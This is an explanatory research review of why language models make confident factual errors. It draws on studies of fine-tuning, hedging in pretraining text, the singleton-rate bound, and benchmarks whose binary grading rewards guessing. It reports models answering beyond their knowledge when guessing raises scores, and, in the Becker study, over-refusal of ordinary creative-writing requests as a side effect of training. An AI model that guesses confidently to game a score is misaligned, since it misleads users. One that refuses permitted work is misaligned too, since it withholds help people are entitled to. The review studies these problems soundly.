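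To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on invented places and the countries they were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the damage came from a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should have done equal harm. After 10,000 invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 points with the codes. With names that were part code, the drop was in between. After a million facts, the drop was 39 points with realistic names and no more than 4 with codes. They concluded that the main cause is interference, in which new facts disturb old ones that the model represents similarly.

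The result does not quite rule out a learned habit, since habits can also generalise by resemblance. A habit of answering questions about codes may not carry over to questions about cities. More importantly, the test questions all concerned facts the model had known, whereas Schulman's argument concerns questions the model could never answer. Interference can explain why a fine-tuned model no longer places Milan in Italy, but not why a model with no information about someone's birthday offers a date. The work of Kaplan and colleagues therefore makes the lost accuracy in the 2024 experiment weaker evidence for Schulman's argument, but does not affect the results of Kang and colleagues.

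The remedy fits this reading. Kaplan and colleagues took a snapshot of the model after one pass over the known facts, then penalised later training for moving the model's output probabilities away from the snapshot's. This cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. The Decoder's account of the talk gives Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model, as an example of the mismatch. The penalty also helped in training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, where accuracy on held-out facts fell 1.7 points from its peak, compared with 7.4 under ordinary SFT. But the snapshot had learned from questions that all had answers, so staying close to it would not teach a model to abstain.

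### Demonstrations that stay within the model's knowledge

If demonstrations teach a model to answer beyond its knowledge, changing them should make it stop. Gekhman and colleagues tested this with the dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model, replacing the answer to every unknown example with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. Multiplying this accuracy by the share of questions answered gives the share of all test questions answered correctly.

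| Response to unknown training examples | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answer, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the best stopping point, relabelling cut wrong answers by about 35 points and right answers by about 7. It also nearly eliminated the harm from long training. The experiment used one model and questions with very short answers, and every wrong answer counted as an error, whatever its wording.

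Relabelling is laborious because the labels fit only one model. *KARL* (2026), which surveys methods of this kind, notes that a developer has to probe each new model extensively to find out what it knows. According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), the trained models also misjudge the limits of their knowledge and may abstain too often or go on making things up.

A longer demonstration can mix facts the model knows with facts it does not. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) therefore split demonstrations into individual claims. It used 3,468 prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. GPT-5 mini wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got an answer that supported it and no more than two got one that contradicted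 it. By this test, Qwen 3 4B knew 79.4% of the factual claims. GPT-5 mini then rewrote each answer without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left.

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen 3 4B on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, then asked both for short biographies of 500 people. Training on the rewritten answers instead of the originals raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supported from 36.0% to 56.2%, and raised refusals from 4 to 252. Supported claims fell by half, from 5,061 to 2,561, while unsupported claims, estimated from these figures, fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. On WildHalu, a test with 500 people, places and other things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page, the supported share rose from 76.6% to 84.2% and refusals rose from 2 to 55.

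Rewriting changed the share of known claims, but it also shortened the answers and added refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled version. Each training set had the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals, and they varied only which factual claims the ordinary answers kept. The table gives the results on the biographies.

| Known share of factual claims in the demonstrations | Requests refused (of 500) | Supported claims | Supported share of claims |
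|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only one learned much from them. The blind guess may explain why. When the ordinary answers contain only known facts, nearly all the unfamiliar questions in the training set are paired with a refusal, so the model learns to refuse unfamiliar questions in general. When the ordinary answers also contain unknown facts, the model is trained on many specific answers to such questions.

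In the table, going from all known claims to half changed the supported share substantially, but going from half to none barely changed it further. A developer who removed only some of the unknown claims might therefore gain little. However, the answers with no known claims were also shorter, averaging 12.6 claims against 16.5.

Much of the improvement comes from the model declining hard requests, and Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that the model writes more accurately when it answers the same share of requests. The model trained on rewritten answers also became more cautious on other tasks. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing.

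Learning from a demonstrator with the same knowledge is not enough to stop a model from inventing facts. Becker and colleagues also tested FLAME, an earlier method in which the model's own answers replace the human ones for factual prompts. With FLAME, 34.0% of claims in biographies were supported, compared with 36.0% for ordinary SFT. A base model invents facts too, and training on its inventions presumably teaches it to keep inventing. The demonstrations have to leave out what the model does not know, whether a person or the model writes them.

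### The evidence on tone and probability

None of these experiments varied tone while holding the facts constant. Replacing an answer with "I don't know" changes both what the demonstration asserts and how sure it sounds. Becker and colleagues removed claims instead of hedging them. A direct test would train copies of one base model on the same answers, hedged in one training set and unhedged in the other, then count the hedges in each model's wrong answers.

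*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) comes closest to this design. Its method samples an answer from the model, splits it into assertions, estimates the model's confidence in each, adds matching hedges, and rejoins the assertions. It then trains the model on the result. Because the assertions come from the model itself, the training adds hedges but no new facts. This tests whether demonstrations can teach a model to hedge, but not whether unhedged demonstrations taught it to answer without hedging.

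Some evidence suggests that demonstrations can teach hedging. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated by default, and that improving them takes explicit prompting or supervised fine-tuning. If hedges work as abstentions did for Kang and colleagues, placing them at random in the demonstrations would only teach a model to hedge at random, so they would need to appear where the model is unsure.

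It is less clear that plain demonstrations strip out hedges that a base model would have used. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025), base models produced far fewer hedges and boosters than instruction-tuned models on the same questions. Zhou and colleagues found that base models used more hedges than boosters. Both results can be true, since the first counts hedges and boosters together and the second compares them with each other. But if base models rarely mark their confidence, much of an assistant's plain tone may come from pretraining, and SFT may only have left it in place.

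*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on multiple-choice questions. On a set of school science questions, both versions of Llama 3.1 8B got 82.2% right, but average stated confidence rose from 49.2% in the base version, which was heavily underconfident, to 90.4% in the tuned version, which was somewhat overconfident. Qwen 2.5 7B remained underconfident after tuning, with 60.4% stated confidence and 81.6% accuracy. However, the calibration error of its internal probabilities on MMLU rose from 4.4 to 21.3 points, while accuracy hardly changed. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of demonstrations, because the tuned versions of Llama and Qwen had also gone through preference tuning.

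Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, propose that SFT could inflate probabilities because its loss treats the demonstrated token as the only right one. The loss keeps falling until that token's probability reaches 1, even if the fact has weak support. They add a penalty on tokens that state risky facts. It is proportional to −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the demonstrated token, so it grows as the model becomes more certain. They report better results than ordinary SFT on factual benchmarks, which fits their explanation, but those benchmarks measure whether answers are right or supported by a source, not whether the probabilities are calibrated.

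### Whether later training undoes the habit

Schulman expected reinforcement learning to fix much of the problem. In his view, demonstrations can show a model how to admit uncertainty, but the model has to learn when to do so from feedback on its own answers. A commenter on Goldberg's essay objects that in the InstructGPT paper, SFT models made things up less often than RLHF models did. That measurement covered tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt. Goldberg's argument is limited to questions that a model has to answer from memory, so the InstructGPT figures do not count against it.

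Kang and colleagues tested the repair on biographies. They started from an SFT version of Llama 2 7B and trained it further with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Leng and colleagues also used. They trained the reward model to give +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. The share of true facts rose only from 47% after SFT to 53%, because the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. Its training data consisted of scored answers from GPT-3.5, which included true facts that the reward model had not learned, so unfamiliar claims often came with high scores. When the researchers instead trained it on answers from the same Llama model it was built on, the unfamiliar claims in its training data were mostly false, and the share of true facts rose to 64%.

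That result adds another way a reward model can learn to favour confident errors even if its raters are unbiased. Its training data may contain good answers that state facts the model had not learned.

The later stages of a full training pipeline can also reduce the habit. Becker and colleagues ran the biography test on the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. After SFT, the model refused 9 of the 500 requests, and Wikipedia supported 30.7% of its claims. After DPO, it refused 200 and 45.7% of its claims were supported. After reinforcement learning, it refused 229 and 51.8% were supported. On WildHalu, the supported share barely changed, from 77.9% after SFT to 78.5% after reinforcement learning. So the later stages mostly taught the model to decline requests about obscure people, and nearly half the claims in the biographies it still wrote lacked support.

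Changing the demonstrations achieved something similar without those stages. Starting from the Olmo 3 7B base model, Becker and colleagues compared SFT on the original Open Assistant answers with SFT on rewritten ones. With the rewritten answers, refusals on the biographies rose from 3 to 120 and the supported share rose from 37.3% to 47.3%. On WildHalu, the supported share rose from 77.9% to 82.7%, higher than for any official checkpoint. They did not apply DPO or reinforcement learning to the model trained on rewritten answers, so it is unknown whether later training would add to these gains or teach the model to guess again.

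## The case that confidence comes from pretraining text

The experiments on demonstrations did not settle where an assistant's plain tone comes from. Base models seldom mark their confidence, so an assistant may get this tone from its pretraining text. Pretraining could produce overconfidence in two ways. First, people who do not know an answer seldom write one down, so most written text sounds sure, and a model that imitates it will sound sure too. Second, a model fitted to a finite corpus has to make errors on rare facts, whatever the tone of the corpus. Phrase counts give mixed support to the claim about style. The statistical claim has been proved, but the proof does not cover how confidently a model states its errors.

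### Hedges and boosters in written text

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted how often five hedges and seven boosters appear in the Stack Exchange section of the Pile, a large public pretraining dataset. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, so its text separates people asking from people who think they can answer. If writers used boosters when they knew something, boosters should be more common in answers than in questions.

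| Uses per million words | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five hedges ("I think", "it could be" and others) | 222.3 | 436.2 |
| Seven boosters | 279.6 | 103.7 |
| "I know" alone | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| The other six boosters ("I'm sure", "it must be" and others) | 34.4 | 34.7 |

Hedges were about twice as common in answers as in questions, and boosters were less than half as common. This counts against the simple explanation that models sound sure because the answers in their training text are full of confident phrases.

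The result for boosters, however, depends on the phrase "I know", which makes up 88% of the boosters in questions and presumably often introduces background there ("I know how to do this in Python, but…"). Without it, boosters are equally common in questions and answers. The result for hedges is more robust. Without "I think", the other four hedges still appear 134 times per million words in answers, compared with 60 in questions.

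Many of these phrases also have little to do with confidence. In samples of them, Zhou and colleagues found "I think" in answers that gave polite instructions, and "I'm sure" in questions whose writers admitted ignorance ("I'm sure it's a simple error"). Of the 100 uses of "100%" they read, 44 negated the phrase, and 22 expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three expressed complete certainty. A model that imitates such text has little chance to learn that people use boosters when they know the answer.

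Their experiments with prompts fit this reading. They put a phrase after each trivia question and let GPT-3's base model, davinci, continue. Averaged over four question sets, its accuracy was 47% after hedges and 40% after boosters. Verbs that presuppose a fact, as in "We realize it's…", accounted for most of the gap. Accuracy was unrelated to how predictable the phrase was to the model, so how common a phrase was did not seem to matter. The experiment shows how a base model responds to expressions of confidence in its prompt, which may differ from how it uses them.

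The counts cannot show whether people who lack an answer stay silent, because silence leaves no text to count. But hedges were rare even in answers, where they were most common. The five hedges appeared about 64 times per thousand answers, so at least 93% of answers contained none of them, though some will have contained others, such as "probably". Plain assertion is the normal way to write an answer, and readers in the capital-city experiment relied on plain openings about as much as on boosters. A narrower version of the style claim is therefore still plausible, in which a model could learn to sound sure from text with few boosters because most of that text contains no hedges either.

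### Base models hedge by convention

If hedging in base models follows the conventions of their training text, it should not track what the models know. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, tested this on eight small base models. They trained one from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese. The others were four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese ones.

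They first checked whether the models' probabilities separated real history from invented history. They measured this with perplexity, the inverse of the geometric-mean token probability, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. For the Classical Chinese model, average perplexity was 31 on 92 real events, 75 on 92 invented ones and 133 on 92 prompts that attached a fictional act to a real event, such as a poet who passed the imperial examination and then presented the art of flying. Six of the eight models had higher perplexity on invented history than on real history. The exceptions were the two smallest Japanese models.

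Chen and colleagues then counted phrases of doubt in the models' continuations of familiar and unfamiliar questions.

| Training text | Models | Hedging on familiar questions | Hedging on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 1 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| English web pages | 4 | 2.7% to 5.7% | 3.7% to 4.7% |
| Japanese Wikipedia and web text | 3 | 0% to 0.7% | 0% to 0.7% |

None of the models hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. The Classical Chinese model hedged more on familiar ones, probably because its texts contain courtesies such as "this foolish minister does not know", which speakers used before giving a detailed answer. The model had learned both the courtesy and the kind of question it accompanies. Chen and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive, because the figures come from seven checkpoints of a single training run.

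The study's largest model has only 1.56 billion parameters, its Japanese models answered just ten questions each, and its keyword search will miss some hedges. The three groups of models differ in language and size as well as training text, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that the text alone determines how often a model hedges. Chen and colleagues conclude that admitting ignorance requires explicit training such as RLHF, but they did not train any model that way, and Kang and colleagues got a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions with demonstrations alone.

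Assistants may keep some of these conventions. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, found that hedges and boosters vary widely between kinds of text, such as news, books and Reddit comments. They ranked the phrases by frequency in these texts and in six commercial assistants' answers to exam questions. The rankings agreed moderately, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement.

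But Ulmer and colleagues could not check whether the assistants had trained on those texts, and later training might produce the same pattern. Boosters outnumbered hedges in three of the four instruction datasets they examined, although most of the phrases there were neutral or ambiguous. The prompt also made a difference. Assistants told to play a citizen answering a monarch almost always added some expression of confidence or doubt, but most of them often added none when asked the same questions without a role.

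### Tracing stated confidence to training examples

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to connect individual confidence statements to the training data using a method they call TracVC. They applied it to 11 open models from the OLMo and Llama families, counting checkpoints, with questions from five sets.

They first asked a model a question, then asked for the probability that its answer was correct. Next, they searched the training data for two groups of ten examples with overlapping words. The content group resembled the question and answer, and the confidence group resembled the request for a probability and the number that the model gave. They scored each example d by comparing two gradients, vectors that show how a small change in the model's weights would change its loss:

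influence(d) = cos(∇ℓ(d), ∇ℓ(z))

Here z is the whole exchange, from the question to the stated probability, and ℓ is the loss. The reasoning is that one small training step on d changes the loss on z by about

−η ∇ℓ(d) · ∇ℓ(z)

where η is the size of the step. If the gradients point the same way, a step that makes d more probable also makes z more probable. The cosine keeps the direction and ignores the length of the gradients.

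For each question, Xia and colleagues compared all ten content examples with all ten confidence examples and counted how often each kind had the higher score. The ratio of content wins to confidence wins was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, so content examples won about 44% of the comparisons. For the smaller OLMo2-7B it was 1.42, or about 59%. These figures combine pretraining data with data from later stages, and with pretraining data alone the ratios were 0.75 and 1.12. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may imitate the language of certainty without grounding it in relevant content.

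Gradient similarity is weak evidence of cause. It describes one small step from one set of weights, whereas a causal claim is about what the model would have said if it had never trained on the example. Removing a web page may change nothing if thousands of other pages have similar content. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that these scores can predict the effects of retraining poorly, so they report totals and do not interpret single examples.

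The scores may also have little to do with the confidence that the method is supposed to explain. When Xia and colleagues left the stated probability out of z, the ratios hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.75 for the larger model and from 1.42 to 1.41 for the smaller. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the scores mostly reflect the question, the answer and the request. The ratio also does not depend on whether the examples push confidence up or down, so a low ratio does not show that the training text made a model overconfident. And because the search used the same pretraining corpus for both OLMo2 models, the text alone cannot explain why their ratios fall on opposite sides of 1.

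### Why fitting text forces errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every statement in the corpus is true. Their statistical argument links writing a valid text to the easier task of recognising one, and it does not depend on the tone of the corpus.

Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. In the "is it valid?" problem, a classifier has to say which set a text belongs to. Half of its test examples come from the same distribution as the corpus, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are random draws from E. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem then says

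err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

On the left, err is the probability that a text sampled from the model is an error. On the right, err_iiv is the share of test examples that the model misclassifies. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is a calibration gap, meaning the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of real text that falls among them.

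The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test, in which each error has a weight of 1/(2|E|). The classifier accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that weight. The classifier rejects a valid text only if the model gives it very little probability. But a calibrated model must give all the rejected texts, as a group, the same total probability they have in real text. Most of the rejected texts are errors, so most of that probability goes to errors.

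Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. Suppose the model gives the accepted texts a total probability of 70%, but they make up only 60% of real text. Scaling their probabilities down would lower the loss, so training tends to close the gap. A small δ is a weaker kind of calibration than the match between confidence and accuracy that ECE measures, because δ only compares totals on either side of a single threshold.

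The theorem covers any cause of misclassification, including a model that represents language poorly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun it needs comes before those two words. Birthdays cause errors because no pattern connects a person to a date, so a model that has not seen the date has to guess.

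### The case of birthdays that appear once

For facts without a pattern, the bound depends on the share of training statements whose fact appears only once. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. If a corpus contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, the singleton rate is 20%.

Singletons indicate how much the corpus has left out. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next statement is about someone new roughly equals the share of statements so far that are about someone mentioned only once. In the example, about one new statement in five will be about a person whose birthday the model has never seen. If the model gives a date anyway, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

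The exact bound for such facts, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, 2/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. Suppose that birthdays make up the whole corpus, that 20% of the statements are singletons, and that the model is calibrated, so δ is zero. With a billion examples, the third term is another 0.5 points, and the model must err on at least 18.9% of prompts. With a million examples, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues' rule that 20% singletons mean at least 20% errors leaves out these corrections.

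They also show that the bound is nearly tight. With a billion examples, some calibrated learner has an error rate of at most 20.0%. So in this idealised setting, the singleton rate roughly determines the error rate of a good calibrated model, rather than only setting a minimum.

The capitals of countries have a singleton rate near zero, and base models rarely get them wrong. The explanation fits references to books and articles less well, because models have often invented references even though a real one usually appears in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. If so, these errors would still come from pretraining, but rare facts would not be the cause.

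### Why adding "I don't know" is not enough

Adding admissions of ignorance to the corpus would not eliminate errors. The theorem already counts "I don't know" as a valid response to every question, and in their proof Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated learner to show why errors remain.

Suppose the corpus answers 60% of birthday questions with a date and 40% with "I don't know", regardless of how well known the person is. When the learner has seen a person's birthday, it matches the corpus, giving the right date 60% of the time and abstaining 40% of the time. When it hasn't, it still abstains 40% of the time, but otherwise picks one of the 365 dates at random, so it is wrong about 59.8% of the time.

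More abstentions in the corpus lower the error rate because the model abstains more often. But it abstains equally often whether or not it has memorised a person's birthday. The control model that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned did the same. The abstentions in a corpus cannot easily match the gaps in a model's knowledge, because writers do not know what a future model will fail to learn. An obituary writer, for example, knows the date of birth and states it, even if no other text in the corpus does.

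A model that always says "I don't know" has an error rate of zero but a large calibration gap. It gives abstention a probability of 100% when the corpus abstains 40% of the time, so δ is 0.6 and the bound falls below zero. The theorem applies to models that reproduce the frequencies of their training text, and later training can move an assistant away from those frequencies. An assistant that always abstains is a worse predictor of the corpus, but its stated confidence can still match its accuracy.

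### Tests in small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the theorem, which leaves out prompts and abstentions. The journal lists the two people who proved that version among the study's reviewers. Miao and Kearns first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on facts about films. Each fact consisted of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100% by changing how often facts repeated. As the singleton rate rose, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 to about 50%. It stayed below the singleton rate because the models were miscalibrated, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from that rate.

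Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again made fewer false statements when the singleton rate was lower. This supports the predicted direction, but they did not treat the bound as an exact formula, and fine-tuning on biographies with a fixed set of attributes is very different from pretraining on trillions of tokens of varied text.

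Their other experiment deliberately made the models miscalibrated. In the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last third of training. False statements fell by about 40%, while miscalibration rose. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. But in the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current assistants, repetition early in training cut false statements by 8% to 10%, and late repetition increased them.

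Repetition makes a model favour some facts more strongly than their frequency warrants, so it samples fewer of its uncertain guesses. Its probabilities become more overconfident, but its text contains fewer falsehoods. Developers could therefore disagree about whether the model had improved, depending on which of the two they measured.

### Overconfidence about strangers

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues found in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) that pretraining can also push probabilities too high. They trained a small model, with 44 million non-embedding parameters, on invented biographies that gave each person's birthplace, employer and other details.

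The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each detail was overall, such as how many people came from each city. Its performance then stayed level for a long time while it developed an internal mechanism for looking up a person by name. Finally, it began to learn which details belonged to whom.

At that last step, when the model began to learn facts about individuals, it started to favour particular wrong cities for people who were not in its training data. Earlier in training, it had given each city a probability equal to its overall frequency, which is the best prediction when there is no information about a person. After that step, it was still less confident overall about strangers than about the people it had trained on, so its probabilities carried some information about what it knew.

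This result qualifies the claim that pretraining produces calibrated models. A low loss on the training distribution does not ensure that a model is calibrated about people outside it. But the experiment may exaggerate the problem. All the training biographies came from a fixed population, so training never penalized the model for confident guesses about someone new. Web text constantly introduces new names, and a model that guessed too confidently about them would have a higher loss. How much of the effect remains in large-scale pretraining is unknown.

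### How a calibrated model can sound overconfident

Evidence that base models are fairly well calibrated seems to count against the pretraining account, because it is hard to see how pretraining could cause overconfidence if it makes a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Kalai and colleagues cite such evidence themselves, and it is also relevant to comparing models before and after assistant training.

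As with the invented birthdays, the reader sees a flat statement and not the low probability behind it. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the opening "The population of Mars is approximately", and it continued with "6.6 billion people" and a figure for population density. Of the English models, GPT-2 XL separated real from invented history most clearly in its probabilities, but its wording did not hedge significantly more on unfamiliar questions.

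The statistical claim therefore explains a confidently worded error only when combined with the style claim. The model gets the answer wrong because the fact is rare in its pretraining text, and it doesn't hedge because it learned from that text to state things plainly. None of this requires raters, demonstrations or a reward, so base models can make such errors before any assistant training.

The same reasoning does not extend to errors to which the model gives high probability. A calibrated model should be wrong on no more than about 5% of the answers to which it gives a probability of at least 0.95. When an assistant gives high probabilities to many wrong answers, either pretraining left it miscalibrated on those questions, as in the experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, or a later stage of training raised the probabilities.

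Pretraining also only partly explains why finished assistants fail to abstain. In the example where 40% of the answers in the corpus are "I don't know", abstention is by far the most probable single answer about a stranger's birthday, since each date has a probability of only 0.16%. A rule that always selected the most probable complete answer would therefore abstain, but real models generate one token at a time, and once the text reads "She was born on", only dates are likely to follow. To correct this, later training would need to make abstention more likely when probability is spread across many dates, but it would not need to supply the missing birthdays. Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks grade answers for the failure to make this correction.

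## The case that benchmarks reward guessing

According to the grading account, developers have little reason to train a model to abstain, because the benchmarks they use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues make the best-known case for this in their *Nature* article. Their proof that guessing raises scores on such benchmarks takes only two steps, but it is much harder to show that this scoring made any actual model guess.

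### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best choice under binary grading:

- An abstention scores 0, while an answer with probability p of being correct scores p on average.
- At least one plausible answer is correct, so the probabilities of the plausible answers add up to at least 1, and some answer has a p above 0.

The result holds however little information the model has. If it guesses a random birthday for each of 365 strangers, it gains one point on average and loses nothing for its errors. The proof assumes that abstaining is never the correct answer, which some tests deliberately violate. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, is which of two people seen fleeing an explosion probably planted the bomb. The text gives no evidence either way, so "I don't know" is correct.

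Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions, knows the answers to 60, and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses, it finishes with 70 right and 30 wrong on average. If it abstains, it finishes with 60 right and none wrong. The better policy depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

| Points lost per error | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
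|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

For a penalty of L points per error, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when

p > t = L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 therefore makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 only above 75%, and a penalty of 9 only above 90%. In the example, a penalty of one third of a point would set the threshold at 25%, and the two policies would both score 60.

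An examiner can get the same effect by giving partial credit for abstentions instead of penalizing errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and an error earns 0. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which equals −L. So 75% credit for "I don't know" creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 points per error.

The argument concerns abstention, one of the three senses of overconfidence. Binary grading can explain why an assistant answers when it should abstain, but it gives a developer no direct reason to remove hedges or inflate probabilities. A multiple-choice score depends only on the chosen letter, so "I think it's B" earns as much as "It's definitely B", and a model that chooses B gets the same score whether it gave B a probability of 0.4 or 0.99. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, incorrect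 and abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards in mid-2025. Two of these, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The others are SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Nine of the ten benchmarks give essentially no credit for abstaining. MMLU-Pro and GPQA, for example, are multiple-choice exams with no "I don't know" option, and on SWE-bench an admission of being stuck scores the same as a faulty patch.

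The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user conversations on a ten-point scale. Even there, abstaining may score worse than inventing an answer. Under the grading instructions, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues inferred the possible penalty for abstaining from these instructions and did not test it by submitting abstentions.

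The survey covers prominent leaderboards, not a random sample of benchmarks. HELM contains hundreds of other tests, some of which credit abstentions, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. But developers advertise their results on the surveyed benchmarks. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reports scores on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on all three.

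At least one prominent ranking now penalises guessing. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compiles its Intelligence Index from nine evaluations. One of them, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives abstentions zero. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations, so abstaining can now raise a headline score. Binary grading remains common in the company's other tests. For example, according to its methodology page, EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, a test of office software tasks, gives credit only if the model succeeds on a single attempt.

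A penalty also does not guarantee that the model that guesses least comes first. If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly and gives wrong answers to a share g of the rest, its score with a penalty of 1 is

a − g(1 − a)

A model with 50% accuracy that guesses on 60% of the rest scores 0.20. Halving its guessing would raise the score to 0.35. Raising its accuracy to 60% instead would raise the score slightly more, to 0.36.

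The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the first AA-Omniscience ranking with 13 points on a scale from −100 to 100, mainly because of its accuracy. Only four of the 40 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by answering "I don't know" to every question.

### A check that cut errors but lowered accuracy

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces errors. They tested four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

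The published results include accuracy and a score that subtracts one point per error. The difference between the two is the error rate, and the remaining responses are abstentions. The table gives rates calculated this way, which may be off by about a percentage point because the published scores are rounded.

| Model | Right, wrong, abstained without the check | Right, wrong, abstained with the check |
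|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

The check cut errors by about two thirds in three of the models and by a third in Claude Opus 4.5, but it lowered accuracy in all four. Gemini 3 Pro avoided 19 errors per 100 questions and lost 10 right answers, so the check raises its score only if the benchmark deducts more than 10/19 of a point, or about half a point, per error. For the other three models, an even smaller penalty would be enough. Plain accuracy doesn't penalize errors, so the check makes the models look worse.

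A developer might reject the check because it lowers accuracy, or because it requires three responses from the model instead of one. Kalai and colleagues did not adjust for the extra responses. No developer was choosing between the versions, so the experiment shows only which one a given score would favour.

They propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. A question might come with a note that abstaining earns 75% credit, or that only correct answers count and the model should make its best guess. With the second note, the check no longer lowered accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 without the check and 0.73 with it, and the other three models gained one or two points.

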